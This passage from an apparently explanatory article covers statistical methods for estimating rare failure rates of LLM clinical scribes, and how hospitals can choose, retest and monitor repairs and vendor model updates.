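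The method works poorly if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose one of the failed drafts is ten times as likely under the original model as under the altered one. That draft gets a weight of 10 and alone raises the estimate by 2 percentage points, or 200 times the true rate. To prevent this, Angell and colleagues keep the two models similar. They can blend the two models' choices at each token, or have the altered model write only the opening and the original model write the rest. They choose these settings by trying different options on some of the inputs.

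Angell and colleagues tested this method on five open models. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. However, their check on the rarest failures was weak, because they compared the estimates with 10,000 plain runs per request. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of those runs fails. They acknowledge that this benchmark is less reliable for very low probabilities.

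The tests covered harmful requests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. The hallucination test used 20 leading questions, including one about the mating habits of a "Pacific Tree Octopus". Inventing facts in response to such questions is very different from leaving an allergy out of a clinical note.

When a failure is this rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as they can when it screens notes. A clinician could rule out the false alarms by reading the hundred or so flagged drafts, which is much easier than reading all 100,000.

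### Other ways to sample rare failures

Angell and colleagues use examples of the failure to alter the model, but a hospital may not have any. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for examples by training the altered model on a score that rises as the output gets closer to the failure. They estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, but only with two small models. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, on average 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

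Their analysis also suggests a problem with long outputs such as clinical notes. A draft's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences compound. A consistent 1% difference per token becomes a factor of about 54 over 400 tokens.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The software starts many drafts, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely each seems to fail. It then copies drafts from the groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from the others. Suppose 5 of 100 unfinished drafts look likely to omit an allergy. The software might continue 50 copies drawn from those 5 and 50 drawn from the other 95. Each copy in the first group would then count for 0.1% of the total and each in the second for 1.9%, so the groups still represent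 5% and 95% of drafts. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The software needs access to the model's internal activity to judge which drafts are likely to fail.

A hospital that rents a model through an interface usually has neither its weights nor its internal activity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, a preprint from September, need only prompts and responses. Their method, RARETRAP, works as follows:

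1. Software generates 1,000 artificial prompts from random numbers and scores the severity of each response.
2. It keeps the 100 most severe cases and makes small changes to their prompts, accepting only those whose responses are at least as severe as the cut-off. This produces a new group of 1,000.
3. It repeats the selection until enough responses reach the target severity, then multiplies the shares from each round.

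Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would produce at least 6,000 tokens. They kept the top tenth in each of three rounds, and 23.3% of the last group reached that length. Using 3,700 evaluations, they estimated the probability as 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000.

This method estimates a probability across artificial prompts, whereas the other three estimate how often repeated runs on one input fail. The prompts are strings of tokens that do not resemble medical records, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of them. Using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that the figures do not estimate how often failures occur in real use.

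RARETRAP also requires failures that vary in degree, such as excessive response length, which can rise in steps from 500 tokens to 6,000. A note either mentions the allergy or doesn't. A hospital could instead count the missing facts in each draft, but the drafts missing the most facts may not be the ones that omit the allergy.

| Method | Access it needs | What varies | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
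| Altered activity (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and examples of the failure | Runs on one input | Harmful answers, sycophancy, hallucination |
| Altered weights (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a score to guide training | Runs on one input | More than 300 defined events in two small models |
| Copying promising drafts (Liu and colleagues) | Internal activity and control over unfinished drafts | Runs on one input | Safety tasks, including toxic stories |
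| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | Artificial prompts | Over-long and repetitive responses |

No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on clinical notes. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could try the first three. For a commercial scribe, only the vendor or the model's developer could run them.

### Choosing a repair

Once reruns have identified the cause, several repairs may be possible. Each can introduce an error of its own.

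| Repair | When it may help | Possible new error |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the input | The model overlooks facts in long records | The step removes the only note that mentions an allergy |
| Split the input | Shortening would lose too much | "Stopped after a rash" becomes attached to the wrong drug |
| Filter the trigger | One word or phrase causes the failure | The filter deletes or reverses a clinical fact |
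| Change the prompt | The model has the fact but misuses it | A new instruction makes another kind of error more common |
| Change the model | The failure persists with every prompt | The new model has different, unknown failures |
| Withdraw the tool | The failure is dangerous and no repair works | Clinicians make more mistakes because they are rushed or out of practice |

A filter that corrects a known error leaves the rest of the text alone, but it can introduce new errors. Suppose a hospital confirms that a scribe mishandles "null" and installs a filter that changes it to "no". "Null demyelination" becomes "no demyelination", which is correct. But a geneticist's "null mutation", which means that a gene makes no working product, becomes "no mutation", so a harmful finding now reads as a normal one. Deleting "narcotic dependent" could hide that a patient takes opioids every day, which matters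 if a doctor is about to stop them. Replacing a phrase with a neutral statement of the same fact is better than deleting it, and a list of permitted replacements is safer than a general rule.

Prompt changes are quick to make and easy to reverse. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) noticed that GPT-4o attributed past events to the current visit. Their prompt had instructions but no examples, so they added examples. However, the model might copy a detail from an example patient into a real patient's summary, so a retest should include a search for such details.

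Duke's instruction to copy medication information word for word should prevent wrong totals, but it might preserve an outdated dose that a better summary would have corrected. Splitting long records has a similar trade-off, because it can add unsupported facts.

Changing the model has the widest effects, because the hospital may use the new model for every task. The change can also reduce omissions but add unsupported statements, as in the simulated ward rounds. The hospital has to repeat its earlier tests, since a length threshold or trigger found in the old model may not exist in the new one.

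Withdrawing the tool becomes harder as clinicians come to depend on it. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, said of AI scribes, "if we turned it off, we might lose a fair number of doctors" (Medical Economics, 2026). Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians can lose skills they no longer practise. They suggest that clinicians regularly do important tasks without AI, and recommend back-up plans for critical functions.

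If failures occur only in telephone consultations or only above 16,000 tokens, the hospital can switch the tool off for those inputs while it tests a repair, instead of withdrawing it everywhere. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* calls for clear criteria for switching scribes off for patients with high-risk speech profiles. These criteria are easier to agree on before an incident.

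### Retesting the repair

To check a repair, the hospital has to run both the old and repaired versions of the tool on the inputs that failed before and compare their failure rates. Testing only the repaired version can make a useless repair look excellent. For example, if the unrepaired tool fails on each of 20 stored inputs in 5% of runs, rerunning each input once will produce about 19 sound notes, because each original failure was partly bad luck.

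The stored cases should come from every task that the repair affects, including tasks where nobody has reported the failure. They should include inputs that failed, similar inputs that did not, and inputs that the repair might damage, such as genetics reports for the filter on "null". By the rule of three, the repaired tool needs about 600 failure-free runs on an input to show that its failure rate there is below 0.5%.

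Developers often adjust a repair until the stored cases pass, so the hospital also needs fresh cases from other patients. Some should contain the suspected cause, which is rare in ordinary notes, and the rest should be ordinary notes, since the repair will affect many more of those. McNemar's test can compare the old and repaired tools, just as it compared the two versions of the input. If 12 inputs fail only with the old tool and 2 fail only with the repaired one, the repair has probably reduced the failure. A clinician should still read the 2 new failures closely, because one fatal overdose would do more harm than 12 missing follow-up dates.

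The graders should therefore look for any serious failure, not just the one the repair was meant to stop. Even if all 300 drafts are sound, a new failure could still occur in up to 1% of notes, so it makes sense to introduce the repair in one clinic first and keep the old version available.

A small change in an average score means little unless the hospital knows how much the score varies between identical runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with quotations. In three rounds with identical settings, one of GPT-5.4 mini's scores was 60.3, then 68.8, then 66.7. A hospital that had changed its prompt after the first round might have credited the new prompt with the 8.5-point rise.

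A stable average can also hide changes in individual cases. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar overall scores but differed from one another on 14 to 20 of 408 classifications. The retest should keep the result for every input so that reviewers can see whether a fixed error, such as a missing allergy, has returned while another has disappeared.

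### Updates by the vendor

A repair that works with one model may fail with the next, especially if it relies on a carefully worded prompt. The hospital should rerun the stored cases before it accepts an announced update, and add fresh cases if the new model will be used for several tasks. The model can also change while other settings stay the same. This happened at *Trial Files*, a service that summarises clinical trials for doctors, which used three OpenAI models in succession between June 2023 and February 2025.

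The fixed set of inputs suggested earlier can reveal unannounced updates if the hospital runs it every week. The hospital can track the share of drafts that contain each important fact, along with the drafts' average length. Comparing the exact wording won't work, since many models produce new wording every time. The hospital should track these measures for several weeks before relying on them, so that it knows how much they normally vary.

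Suppose the set has 40 inputs and the hospital runs each five times. If an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 15%, failures should rise from about 10 to 30, which will usually stand out. A rise from 1% to 2% means about 4 failures instead of 2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The set should therefore include inputs on which the old version often failed. If the vendor's update undoes the repair, the failure rate on these inputs may jump from almost zero to half, even though the failure remains rare in ordinary notes.

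The grading has to stay constant too. A vendor can update an LLM judge as well as a scribe, and a stricter judge would make the scribe appear to have got worse. Having the judge regrade a fixed set of old drafts each week can reveal this, because if their grades shift by more than the usual variation, the judge has changed.
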